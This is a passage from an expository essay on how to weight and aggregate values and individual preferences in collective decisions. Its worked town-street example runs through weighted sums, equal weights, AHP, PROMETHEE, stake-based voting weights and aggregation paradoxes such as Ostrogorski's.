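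Maximising the lower score avoids it too, but improvements to the value that already scores higher don't count. The rules chosen this way score 0.03 higher on equality and 0.14 lower on fairness than the rules that maximise the product. That is a good trade only if equality matters much more than fairness at these levels, which the model doesn't establish.

### Values with no common measure

Some philosophers make the more radical objection that certain values are incommensurable. On this view, there may be no fact about how much safety would make up for a given loss of freedom.

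One argument for this uses small improvements. Suppose Ana thinks carefully and concludes that neither the open street nor the closed street is better. If they were equally good, adding a bench to the closed street would make it better. But Ana may still think that neither is better. Then the streets were not equally good, and no pair of numbers can represent her view, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

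Perhaps Ana is simply unsure which is better. Even if she is right, the town has to do something, and whatever it does implies a rate at which it trades freedom for safety. If that rate varies between decisions, the town can end up with less of both than it could have had. Suppose it closes one street, gaining 0.2 on safety and losing 0.6 on freedom, but refuses to close another, which would have gained 0.4 and lost 0.3. If the effects on different streets add up, the town could have had more safety and more freedom by making the opposite decisions.

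This is a good reason to settle on a rate of exchange, but it doesn't show that any particular rate is correct, let alone one to one. Sierra and colleagues tie their need for commensurable values to consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions and rules by their outcomes. Someone who thinks that a right limits what the town may do, whatever the outcome, doesn't have to accept that every value can be traded for others at some rate.

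Values might also be only roughly comparable, as Sen thought people's gains were. Residents who agree that safety deserves between 55 and 70 per cent of the weight can decide to close the street without agreeing on an exact figure, because any weight above about 54 per cent favours closing it.

### Equal weights when the right ones are unknown

Ignorance can be an argument for equal weights. If Ana has no more reason to favour safety than freedom, she should expect each to deserve a weight of one half. The overall score is a weighted sum, so its expected value is the simple mean. But these weights depend on how she lists the values. If she had started with child safety, pedestrian safety and freedom, the same reasoning would have given each a third. The town also isn't completely ignorant, since it knows, for instance, whether there is a school on the street.

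*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* describes a bias in which people tend to give different criteria the same weight, so agreement on equal weights is weak evidence that they are right.

There is better evidence that equal weights work well for making predictions. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed five studies in which people predicted outcomes such as students' grades or psychiatric diagnoses from several measurements. Adding the measurements with equal weights did better than the average human judge in all five. In four of the studies, Dawes could also compare equal weights with weights estimated from some of the cases and tested on others, and equal weights did better in three.

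One of these studies compared ways to predict how professors would later rate psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. An equal-weight sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college correlated at 0.48 with the ratings. A sum with estimated weights correlated at 0.38, and the admissions committee's assessments at 0.19.

Estimated weights can do worse than equal weights because they partly reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes thought they needed at least 15 or 20 cases per measurement to beat equal weights. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that equal weights can do better when the errors in estimating weights are larger than the true differences in importance.

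Later tests have mostly supported this. Graefe (2015), in *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, found that equal weights reduced the error of six of nine models for forecasting US presidential elections, and the average error by 5 per cent. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) compared methods on 60 data sets and found that simple ones, including equal weights, often beat the most advanced, especially when there was little data to learn from, though no simple method did well on every data set. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, recommended simple weights in almost every situation a social scientist is likely to face. But *Simpler Isn't Better* repeated part of their work under what it considers more realistic conditions, and recommended keeping ordinary regression except in very rare cases.

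Even if equal weights always made the best predictions, it wouldn't follow that values should count equally. We can check a prediction against an outcome, such as a student's later grades, but there is no such outcome for Ana's overall judgement of the street. We could learn her weights from what she would choose, but not whether they are the right ones.

Weights also serve a different purpose in prediction, where they reflect how informative a measurement is. Adding a second test of the same ability can improve a prediction, because the errors in the two tests partly cancel. Graefe's most accurate model used all 27 variables from the nine election models. But adding a second version of safety to the town's list just makes safety count for more, without making the decision more accurate.

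Equal weights also predict well partly because different weights often give similar results. Suppose one person counts the first of two measurements double and another counts the second double. If the measurements are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the two people's totals have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes noted that the totals are similar only if the measurements aren't negatively correlated. If the measurements have a correlation of −0.8, the correlation between the totals is zero. Values that conflict, such as safety and freedom, are negatively correlated because options that are better for one tend to be worse for the other.

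Dawes also describes a policy decision that used equal weights. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered, and they named three criteria: how well a bullet stopped someone from shooting back, how likely it was to injure them seriously, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones and combined them with ballistics experts' ratings. The city council accepted the resulting bullet, which was better than the old one at stopping people and less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders.

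Because the new bullet was better on all three criteria, any positive weights would have favoured it over the old one. The experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost identical, so equal weights in effect gave harm two-thirds of the total weight. That may have been right, since the two kinds of harm would fall on different people. Weights mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet matched or beat on both stopping power and harm. Among those eight, more stopping power always meant more harm, so the choice depended on how much extra harm the policymakers would accept for more stopping power, which they had been unable to settle.

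## Unequal weights for values and for people

How much extra harm to accept for more stopping power is the kind of question that a weight answers. If the town gives safety a weight of $w$ and freedom the remaining $1-w$, its score for closing the street is

$$0.400\,w-0.467\,(1-w).$$

This is −0.033 when $w$ is 0.5, reaches zero when $w$ is about 0.54, and is +0.053 when $w$ is 0.6. People can have weights too. If person $i$ has weight $a_i$ and value $v$ has weight $w_v$, and each set of weights adds up to 1, the group's score is

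$$\sum_{i}\sum_{v}a_i\,w_v\,s_{i,v}(x,y).$$

The simple average sets every $a_i$ to $1/n$ and every $w_v$ to $1/m$.

### Rates of exchange

Weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for freedom mean the town would give up to 1.5 points of freedom for one point of safety. The street closes if a point of safety is worth more than about 1.17 points of freedom. Like equal weights, these weights depend on what a point stands for on each scale, so they don't measure how important safety is in general.

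The rate at which one criterion trades off against another can easily change while their weights stay the same, as a model for choosing rules at an airport border shows. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) scores each set of rules on how many of the proposed rules it covers and how little of the budget it uses. In one case, both scores have a weight of 0.5. Asking only local passengers to fill in a form costs 2, and asking all passengers costs 5. With a budget of 5, the narrow rule scores 0.40 and the broad one 0.30. With a budget of 10, the narrow rule scores 0.50 and the broad one 0.55. The airport could afford the broad rule under either budget, but doubling the budget halved the effect of each unit of cost on the score.

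### Asking people for weights

Swing weighting tries to avoid this problem by making the scale part of the question. Ana imagines a plan that is as bad as possible for both safety and freedom, and says which of the two she would raise to its best level if she could raise only one. She gives that improvement 100 points and rates the other against it. If she chooses safety and gives freedom 70, the weights are 100/170 and 70/170, or 0.59 and 0.41. With these weights applied to the whole town's scores, closing the street scores higher. If she gives freedom 90, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47, and keeping it open scores higher.

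The tipping point is about 86, and few people could say with confidence whether they meant 80 or 90. Swing weighting also asks people to imagine plans that nobody has proposed. They may not take full account of the range even when it is mentioned, and they may still spread points too evenly across the list. One check is to ask Ana how much freedom she would give up for a particular gain in safety and see whether her answer implies the same weights.

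The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks how much more important one value is than another, from 1 for equally important to 9 for extremely more important. Suppose Ana answers 3 for safety over freedom, 3 for freedom over quiet, and 5 for safety over quiet. To be consistent, the last answer should have been 9. The method finds weights that fit the answers as a whole, here 0.64 for safety, 0.26 for freedom and 0.10 for quiet, and calculates how inconsistent the answers are so that the analyst knows when to ask again. (With three values, we can get these weights by multiplying together each value's ratios to the other two, taking the cube root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.)

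This question leaves out the range, so people naturally answer it about importance in general, which a weight doesn't measure. The scale is also coarse. If safety and freedom are the only values on the list, the smallest whole-number step above equality is 2, which gives safety a weight of 0.67. A town that thought safety slightly more important would close the street without considering whether a point of safety was worth 1.17 points of freedom.

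Saaty's method has another weakness when it also rescales the options' scores on each criterion to add up to 1. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of one option can change the order of the original options. In their example, option B beats option A by 0.47 to 0.45, but after a copy of B is added, A beats B by 0.37 to 0.29.

### Inferring weights from choices

An analyst could infer weights from people's choices instead of asking how important each value is. Suppose Ana would accept a plan that scores +0.4 for safety and −0.3 for freedom. Her weight on safety must then be above 0.43. If she would refuse a plan that scores +0.2 for safety and −0.3 for freedom, it must be below 0.60. More choices would narrow the range further. Because people's choices aren't perfectly consistent, analysts usually look for the weights that make those choices most probable.

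Whether any weights can explain a person's preferences depends on how the options are scored on each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options. A scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and someone prefers A to B and B to C. If C scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 explain these preferences. If C scores 0.3 and 0.7, no weights do, even though each value still ranks the options in the same order. An analyst who knew only the two rankings, and guessed the second set of scores when the first was correct, would wrongly conclude that this person has no consistent weights.

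Leaving a value off the list causes a different error. If safer streets are usually also quieter, and the analyst leaves out quiet, some of Ana's preference for quiet will be counted as extra weight on safety.

### Turning a ranking into weights

People who can't assign weights to their values may still be able to rank them. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues convert a ranking into weights by giving each value one point more than all the values below it combined, so four values get 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. With the simpler 4, 3, 2 and 1, the three lower values would total 6 points and could together outweigh the top one.

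The problem returns when several rules support the same value. Suppose a country ranks free movement above safety, so free movement gets 2 points and safety 1. A rule letting everyone cross the border freely scores 2. Rules requiring a passport, a security check and a customs form are incompatible with it and score 1 point each for safety, or 3 in total. The country therefore gets the three safety rules even though it ranked free movement first. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) use this example in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* to criticise their own earlier method.

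That method, from *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018), multiplies each value's points by a score from −1 to 1 for how far a rule promotes or demotes the value, much as the town would. To avoid ties, it replaces the one extra point in the formula with a random number between 0 and 1. If the town ranked safety above freedom, freedom's weight would be one random number, and safety's would be that number plus a second. The street would close only if the second number was more than a sixth of the first. If all numbers in the range are equally likely, the street would stay open one time in twelve, so the same ranking and scores could lead to different decisions on different days.

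A fixed formula is more predictable but uses no more information. Under the doubling rule, ranking safety first gives it a weight of 0.67 and closes the street, while ranking freedom first keeps the street open. But a ranking can't show whether safety matters twice as much as freedom or only 1 per cent more.

### Putting one value first

Serramia and colleagues' 2020 method uses only the ranking. It ranks the rules by the values they support, then compares sets of rules lexicographically. The set with the most top-ranked rules wins, and the method counts rules in the next rank only to break a tie. At the airport, free crossing has one top-ranked rule and the safety policy has none, so free crossing wins, even though the safety policy has three rules in the second rank.

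Serramia and colleagues prove that a weighted sum gives the same order if each rule gets one point more than all lower-ranked rules combined. There are six possible safety rules at the airport, so free crossing gets 7 points and each safety rule gets 1. With a hundred safety rules, free crossing would get 101. These weights always put the top value first, but the lesser values can then only break ties, so no amount of safety could justify a passport check.

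Ties are common when we count rules, but rare when scores are decimals. If the town put safety first, it would approve any plan that scored +0.01 for safety and −1 for freedom. Freedom would matter only when two plans were exactly equally safe. The town could decide to ignore differences in safety below 0.1, but its preferences could then form a cycle. Suppose plan A scores 0.16 for safety and 0 for freedom, plan B scores 0.08 and 0.30, and plan C scores 0 and 0.60. B beats A and C beats B on freedom, but A beats C on safety.

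The 2020 method also records only which values a rule promotes. Serramia and colleagues leave how to handle rules that harm a value to future work, so in their example free crossing gets no penalty for making the border less safe.

### Weighting each comparison

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, lets small differences count for nothing without giving any value absolute priority. For each value $v$ and each pair of options, it turns the difference in scores into a strength of preference $P_v(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 for $x$ over $y$. The analyst chooses a threshold below which a difference doesn't matter and another above which the preference is as strong as it can be. The method then adds up these strengths using the weights, and averages each option's results against all the others:

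$$\pi(x,y)=\sum_v w_v\,P_v(x,y),\qquad \phi(x)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y\neq x}\big(\pi(x,y)-\pi(y,x)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $\phi$ is an option's net flow. The best option is the one with the highest net flow. The difference $\pi(x,y)-\pi(y,x)$ lies between −1 and 1, like a pairwise score. Averaging these differences over the other options always gives a ranking, even if the pairwise comparisons form a cycle.

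However, the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose the town gives safety a weight of 0.6 and freedom 0.4, and counts any difference as a full preference. Closing the street is safer and leaving it open is freer, so closing wins. The council then adds a third option, making the open street one-way. Drivers would go faster and have fewer routes, so this is less safe and less free than leaving the street open to two-way traffic, though still freer than closing it.

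| | Net flow with two options | Net flow with three |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | **+0.2** | +0.2 |
| Open | −0.2 | **+0.4** |
| One-way | | −0.6 |

The open street moves into first place because it beats the one-way plan on both values, while the closed street beats that plan only on safety.

The thresholds cause these reversals. Without them, if strength of preference equalled the difference in scores, net flow would rank options by their weighted sums and a third option couldn't change the order. Reversals also become less of a problem as the list grows, because one new option can reverse two others only if their net flows differ by less than $2/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of options before the addition. With 21 options, that limit is 0.1. For a town comparing two or three plans for a street, it is 2 or 1, so even plans with very different net flows can be reversed.

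### Weights for people

A town can weight values by how much it cares about each one. Weighting people unequally needs a different kind of justification, because giving Ana more say leaves less for Ben and Chloe.

One justification is that some people have more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. Stakes are not just a matter of feeling, so someone who feels strongly about a street but never goes near it wouldn't get extra power. If Ana lives on the street and the others live elsewhere, the town might give her a weight of 2 and the others 1. The personal scores of +0.40, −0.10 and −0.40 would then average +0.075, and the street would close.

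Weighting people by their stakes can make sense if the scores don't already measure those stakes. If the residents only voted for or against, and their stakes were 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40, the weighted votes would add up to 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.10. This is the sum of their scores, so the weights would restore the information that voting leaves out. They could do the same for utilities that the town has rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But if the scores already measure how much people stand to gain or lose, weighting them by stakes counts the stakes twice. In an unweighted sum, two people who each gain 0.3 outweigh one who loses 0.5, by 0.6 to 0.5. If we multiply each score by the size of that person's stake, the loss outweighs the two gains by 0.25 to 0.18.

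Philosophers who agree that votes should reflect how a decision affects people still disagree about the formula. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, base their formula on personal autonomy and argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula is open to serious objections.

A town might also give more weight to people who are badly off. If Ana were the poorest resident and had a weight of 1.5, the weighted total would be 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.40 = +0.10. But a fixed weight would still favour her after she became rich, so the weight should depend on her situation. Making it depend on her situation can produce contradictions.

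In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, Sher (2021) examines a proposal by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva to judge small tax changes by weighting each person's gains and losses. The weights can reflect poverty, fairness or how much tax someone has paid, among other things. Sher proves that such weights imply a cycle of tax policies, each judged better than the last, unless the weights have the same structure as in utilitarianism. Roughly, this means that a person's weight may change with their welfare but not with other features of the policy.

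Suppose Ana's weight is 2 when she pays high taxes and 1 when she pays low taxes, and Ben's is always 1.5. While Ana's taxes are high, moving £10 from Ben to her is an improvement. The government then cuts both her taxes and her public services, leaving her exactly as well off as before. Her weight is now 1, so moving the £10 back to Ben is also an improvement. Finally, the government restores her taxes and services, again without changing her welfare, and everyone is back where they started after two improvements and no losses.

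A weight that depends only on a person's welfare passes the test, so the objection does not apply to priority for the worse off in itself. Sher thinks that people who care about other things, such as a right to keep what one earns, should put them directly into an overall ranking of policies. Such a ranking might sometimes favour a fairer policy that leaves everyone slightly worse off, which violates the Pareto condition.

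Survey researchers use unequal weights for a less controversial reason, which is to correct for a sample that doesn't match the population. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each represent a type of resident. Each type is a third of the sample, but Ana's makes up half the town and the other two a quarter each. Dividing each type's share of the town by its share of the sample gives Ana a weight of 1.5 and Ben and Chloe 0.75 each. The mean becomes +0.075 and the street closes. These weights give every resident an equal say, including those outside the sample.

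These weights work only if the people who answered resemble those of the same type who didn't. Large weights also make the result less precise. If half the town belongs to a group that supplies 10 of 100 respondents, each of the 10 gets a weight of 5, and the weighted mean is only about as precise as an unweighted mean of 36 people. No weight can represent a group that is missing from the sample. The heart transplant study asked 26 members of academic communities, and reweighting their answers couldn't show what patients outside those communities would have said.

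### The objection from equal standing

Weighting people by their stakes or need conflicts with a widely held view of democracy. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* says that many political theorists consider giving each person's opinion equal weight to be democracy's defining feature, and quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl on the "intrinsically equal worth" of all human beings. On this view, a town that counts Ana's preference twice insults Ben and Chloe, even if it reaches a better decision about the street.

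Brighouse and Fleurbaey can reply that equal votes are a special case of their principle, because all citizens have comparable stakes in major elections. When stakes differ greatly, equal power lets people with little at stake decide for those with a lot at stake, which is hard to reconcile with equal concern for everyone.

Equal weighting also requires a limit on who is counted. If a town gives each resident one vote, someone who lives just outside the boundary and uses the town's streets every day has no vote. Few people object to having a boundary, but it means that an "equal" vote already gives some affected people a weight of zero.

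In some institutions, delegates need unequal votes for the people they represent to have equal influence. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, ask how many votes delegates from groups of different sizes should have to achieve this. If people's preferences are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere, a delegate's votes should be proportional to the square root of the group's size. A delegate for 40,000 people would then have twice as many votes as a delegate for 10,000. The ratio soon approaches four to one as opinion divides along group lines. This is a good reason to weight delegates unequally, but it doesn't support giving one resident more say than another.

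The objection is strongest against letting officials assess stakes case by case, since whoever sets the weights can decide the result. A town could reduce this danger by choosing a weighting rule in advance, by equal vote, before anyone knows which street the next decision will affect. The rule might, for instance, double the votes of people who live on the street in question. It would still need to rely on facts that residents can't easily exaggerate, such as their address.

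### Several value systems in one society

Researchers can look for groups of people who weight values alike, instead of one set of weights for everyone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in 2025 on choices by 388 Swiss rail travellers. Each traveller chose between two routes nine times, knowing the journey time, the price, the number of changes and the interval between trains. The model had three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. It scored how well a route served each value in the same way for all travellers, but the weights could differ between groups.

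The algorithm puts each traveller in the group whose weights best predict their choices, then adjusts the weights and the shared scores to fit those choices, and repeats. It favours groups that make different choices from one another, and sometimes changes a solution at random to avoid getting stuck on a poor one. With one group, the weights predicted 80.7 per cent of an average traveller's choices. With two groups the figure rose only to 81.5 per cent, but with three it reached 84.5 per cent, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three.

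| Travellers | Time | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.92** |
| 88 | **0.70** | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 38 | 0.05 | **0.89** | 0.06 |

The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, yet business trips made up 23 per cent of the time-conscious group, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample. Shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the cost-conscious group, twice their share of the whole sample. Members of that group also had below-average incomes. This suggests the smaller groups reflect real differences.

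The large weight on comfort is harder to trust. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, the model could rank either as more comfortable. With a single group, it put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that this lack of constraint was the reason. The model's measure of comfort may therefore include whatever else helped to predict choices.

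A model with no separate values predicted 96.4 per cent of choices, even though it treated all the travellers as one person. Its scores didn't correspond to time, cost or comfort, so they couldn't explain anyone's choices in those terms. Some of its advantage may come from memorising individual choices, but that advantage is much larger than the gain from using three groups instead of one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of simple values can't fully explain how people choose.

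Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to sequences of decisions. They simulated 15 firefighters with five sets of weights on professionalism and on saving lives whatever it takes, and 28 users of a self-driving car with 14 sets of weights on reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The simulated agents compared pairs of action sequences, both by each value and overall. From these comparisons, the algorithm learned scores, groups, weights and a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) for each group. During learning, it collected more comparisons between sequences produced by its own policies.

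On comparisons not used in training, the new method predicted the firefighters' overall preferences 96.8 per cent of the time and the car users' 90.8 per cent, compared with 91.5 and 77.1 per cent for the 2025 method. The older method's accuracy was only modestly lower for the firefighters, but the policies trained on its scores fell up to about 47 points short of the best available, compared with about 0.2 for the new method. Scores that predict most comparisons can still be badly wrong about situations the comparisons didn't cover.

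The car users had 14 sets of weights, but the new method found only four to six groups among them. It also sometimes learned two sets of weights that led to the same behaviour. The researchers programmed the simulated agents to prefer whatever had the highest weighted sum, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover such weights, not whether people have them.

Averaging the weights of the three groups of rail travellers in proportion to group size would give comfort a weight of 0.69, time 0.18 and cost 0.13. No group has weights like these, and a third of the travellers care mainly about something other than comfort. A railway can serve the groups separately by selling fast tickets to one and cheap tickets to another, but a town with one street has to make one decision for everyone.

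## Whether to combine people first or values first

The town can reach its decision in two ways. It can combine each resident's scores for safety and freedom into an overall score, then combine those overall scores across residents. Or it can combine everyone's safety scores, do the same for freedom, and then combine the two results. Sierra and colleagues draw these as two routes around a square, from a corner with all the individual scores to the opposite corner with the group's single score. The first route passes through a corner with a score for each person, and the second through a corner with a score for each value.

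With simple averages, both orders give the double mean, because the order in which we add up the entries of a table doesn't affect the total. But this holds only if everyone scores every value. Suppose Ben thinks freedom is irrelevant to the street and scores only safety. Averaging each person's scores first gives +0.40, +0.20 and −0.40, with a mean of +0.067, so the street closes. If we average by value first, safety still averages +0.40 but freedom now averages −0.50, and their mean is −0.05, so the street stays open. Missing scores like Ben's are likely in practice, since Sierra and colleagues expect each individual to adopt their own set of values.

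### Which rules give the same answer both ways

Sierra and colleagues remark that other averages would also give the same result in either order. This is true of weighted averages if each person has a fixed weight and everyone uses the same weights for the values, because each score is then multiplied by the same two weights whether people or values are combined first.

Both routes also give the same result for averages that transform the scores, average the results and then undo the transformation. The geometric mean is one of these, with the logarithm as its transformation. Another uses $-e^{-s}$, which makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, and it gives the town −0.18 by either route. Reapplying the transformation before the second stage cancels undoing it after the first, so both routes average the same transformed scores.

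The order can change the result when people and values are combined by different rules. Suppose the town averages over values but judges a plan by the person who does worst. Ana scores a plan +1 for safety and −1 for freedom, and Chloe scores it −1 and +1. If the town combines values first, Ana and Chloe each average 0, so the plan scores 0. If it combines people first, the worst score is −1 on both values, so the plan scores −1. The first order measures how the worst-off person does overall, while the second counts the worst loss on each value, even if the person who bears it gains as much on another value.

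*On regularity-free characterization of bisymmetric means* (Kiss and Okamura, 2026) proves that only weighted averages of transformed scores give the same result whether people or values are combined first, provided the rule meets two conditions. If all the scores are equal, the rule must return that score, and raising any one score must raise the result. János Aczél proved this for two scores in the 1940s under the further assumption that small changes in the scores never make the result jump, which Kiss and Okamura show is unnecessary.

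Their theorem applies the same rule to the rows and columns of a square table. Aczél and Maksa (1996), in *Solution of the rectangular m × n generalized bisymmetry equation*, allow a different rule for each row and each column. Economists had met this problem when they tried to describe a whole economy with the kind of formula they use for one firm. Suppose a firm's output is the square root of the product of its labour and capital. A firm with 4 units of labour and 1 of capital produces 2, and so does a firm with 1 and 4, for a total of 4. But if we add up the inputs first, the economy has 5 units of each and the formula gives 5.

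Maksa (1999), in *Solution of generalized bisymmetry type equations without surjectivity assumptions*, solved the problem for rules that are continuous and strictly monotonic in every score. For the two routes always to agree, both must in effect rank options by one sum over the whole table,

$$\sum_i\sum_v f_{i,v}(s_{i,v}).$$

Each person-value pair can have its own transformation $f_{i,v}$, and therefore its own weight, but both routes must use the same transformations.

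Some rules that don't respond to every score also give the same result whether they combine people or values first. The minimum does, because either order yields the lowest score in the table. Kiss and Okamura give a stranger example, a rule for pairs of scores that averages them if neither or both are negative, and otherwise halves the negative score and ignores the other. Scores of +0.8 and 0 give +0.4, but +0.8 and −0.01 give −0.005. The median can also ignore changes in individual scores, but its result can depend on the order.

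### Majorities, parties and exam grades

Suppose three people judge a plan by three values and say only whether it is better (+) or worse (−) on each.

| | Safety | Freedom | Quiet | Median over values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | + | + | − | **+** |
| Second person | + | − | + | **+** |
| Third person | − | − | − | **−** |
| **Median over people** | **+** | **−** | **−** | |

The median of three signs is whichever appears at least twice. Two of the three people favour the plan overall, so working person by person gives a plus. But the plan is worse on two of the three values, so working value by value gives a minus. The two methods disagree in 72 of the 512 possible tables, so they would disagree about 14 per cent of the time if coin tosses decided all nine signs.

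This reversal resembles the Ostrogorski paradox, named after Moise Ostrogorski, who complained in the early twentieth century that elections mix many issues together. In *Two-stage discrete aggregation*, Nermuth (1992) describes a version with two parties that disagree on three issues. Sixty per cent of voters side with the Red party on two issues each, split equally among the three possible pairs. The other 40 per cent side with the Black party on all three. If people vote for the party they agree with on most issues, Red wins with 60 per cent of the vote, but Black's position would win a referendum on any single issue by the same share.

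Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, finds the same structure in Condorcet's cycles and in a problem that courts face. Three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. The first judge says yes to both questions, the second only to the breach, and the third only to the contract. Two judges say yes to each question, but only one thinks the defendant is liable.

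Grandi proves that majority voting avoids such contradictions exactly when the logical links between the questions can be stated two questions at a time. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that person gave both majority answers, so the two results are consistent. Three majorities may have no member in common, as in the court, where nobody gave all three of the majority's answers.

Red's defeat on every issue is an extreme case. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* finds that in large electorates the probability of such a complete reversal is below 2 per cent with three issues and close to zero with four. Milder reversals, like the one in the table of signs, are more common.

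The two routes also cannot disagree when a large enough majority of the answers are the same. For the person-by-person route to give a minus, more than half the people must give a minus on more than half the values, so more than a quarter of all answers must be minus. The same threshold applies to the value-by-value route. If at least three-quarters of the answers are plus, both routes therefore give a plus. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends a rule of this kind to voters who weight issues differently.

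Nermuth proves that a cleverer voting rule could not avoid the problem altogether if it follows unanimous answers, ignores who gave which answer, and never moves in the opposite direction when someone changes their answer. For yes-or-no questions, different ways of grouping the answers always lead to the same result only if one answer wins whenever anybody gives it. For example, the town could let any resident block a plan on the basis of any value, but then it would hardly ever change anything.

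Rounding can cause similar trouble even when the rule is an average. In another of Nermuth's examples, a university averages four exam grades in each of five subjects, rounds to a whole number, then averages the subject grades and rounds again. The best grade is 1. One student has thirteen 1s, five 2s and two 3s, and another has six 1s, ten 2s and four 3s. The first student did better, but her rounded subject grades average 1.6 and the second student's average 1.4, so she gets a 2 overall and he gets a 1. Averaging all twenty exams directly gives 1.45 for her and 1.9 for him, so she gets the 1 and he gets the 2. A town that averages scores should therefore leave any rounding to the end.

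### When people weight values differently

Sierra and colleagues expect the order to matter in general because people may combine their values in different ways. It can matter even when everyone uses a weighted average, if their weights differ. Suppose Ana gives safety a weight of 0.7, Ben 0.2 and Chloe 0.6, and each gives the remaining weight to freedom.

| | Weight on safety | Safety | Freedom | Score with own weights |
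|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.60 |
| Ben | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.28 |
| Chloe | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.30 |
| **Mean** | 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.467 | **+0.007** |

If each resident applies their own weights, the mean is +0.007 and the street closes. If the town instead averages the weights and applies them to the average scores, it gets 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.467 = −0.033, and the street stays open.

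To see where the gap comes from, let $w_i$ be person $i$'s weight on safety, $f_i$ their freedom score, and $d_i$ their safety score minus their freedom score. Their overall score is $f_i+w_id_i$. With bars for means over people, the person-by-person result is $\bar f+\overline{wd}$ and the value-by-value result is $\bar f+\bar w\,\bar d$. The difference is

$$\overline{wd}-\bar w\,\bar d=\operatorname{Cov}(w,d),$$

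the covariance between the weights and the score differences, which is positive when people with higher weights on safety tend to have larger differences. In the town, $d_i$ is 1.0 for Ana, 0.6 for Ben and 1.0 for Chloe, so the covariance is 0.473 − 0.433 = 0.040. (With more values, the gap is the sum of the covariances between weights and scores for each value.)

The gap is positive because Ben, who cares least about safety, also sees the smallest difference between the plan's effects on safety and on freedom. If Ana and Ben swapped weights, the value-by-value result would stay the same, but the person-by-person result would fall to −0.06. The gap disappears if everyone has the same weights or everyone gives the same scores. In the model of Swiss rail travellers, for example, people differed only in their weights, so averaging in either order would give the same result.

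The town could also work value by value without losing the information in the covariance, if it gave each resident influence over a value's score in proportion to their weight on that value. On safety, Ana would have 47 per cent of the influence, Ben 13 and Chloe 40. On freedom, Ana would have 20 per cent, Ben 53 and Chloe 27. Safety then scores +0.487 and freedom −0.473, which average to +0.007 again. The gap arises because the town averages weights separately from scores, not because it adds up in a different order.

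Personal weights also cause problems when people vote on several issues. Baharav and colleagues prove that if everyone weights the issues alike, some package of decisions always has at least as many supporters as opponents and matches the majority view on issues that together carry more than half the total weight. But if voters have even two different sets of weights, every package with that much support can be arbitrarily far from the majority view on the separate issues.

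### Which order respects people's views

Averaging people's weights and scores separately before combining them can overrule a unanimous group. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a plan to remove the kerbs so that cars and pedestrians share the street. Ana gives safety a weight of 0.9 and freedom 0.1, and scores the plan +0.2 for safety and −1 for freedom. Ben gives safety a weight of 0.1 and freedom 0.9, and scores the plan −1 for safety and +0.2 for freedom. Each has an overall score of +0.08, so both want the plan. But their average weight for each value is 0.5 and their average score for each is −0.4, so combining the averages gives the plan −0.4. This violates the Pareto condition, which averaging their overall scores would satisfy.

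How strongly this argument supports working person by person depends on what the scores measure. If Ana expects slightly fewer accidents and Ben expects many more, at least one of them is mistaken, and they agree on the plan only because of that mistake. If both accepted the average estimates, both would oppose the plan, whatever weights they gave the values. The town then has good reason to average the estimates before anyone applies their weights. Once everyone uses the same scores, combining people first gives the same result as combining values first.

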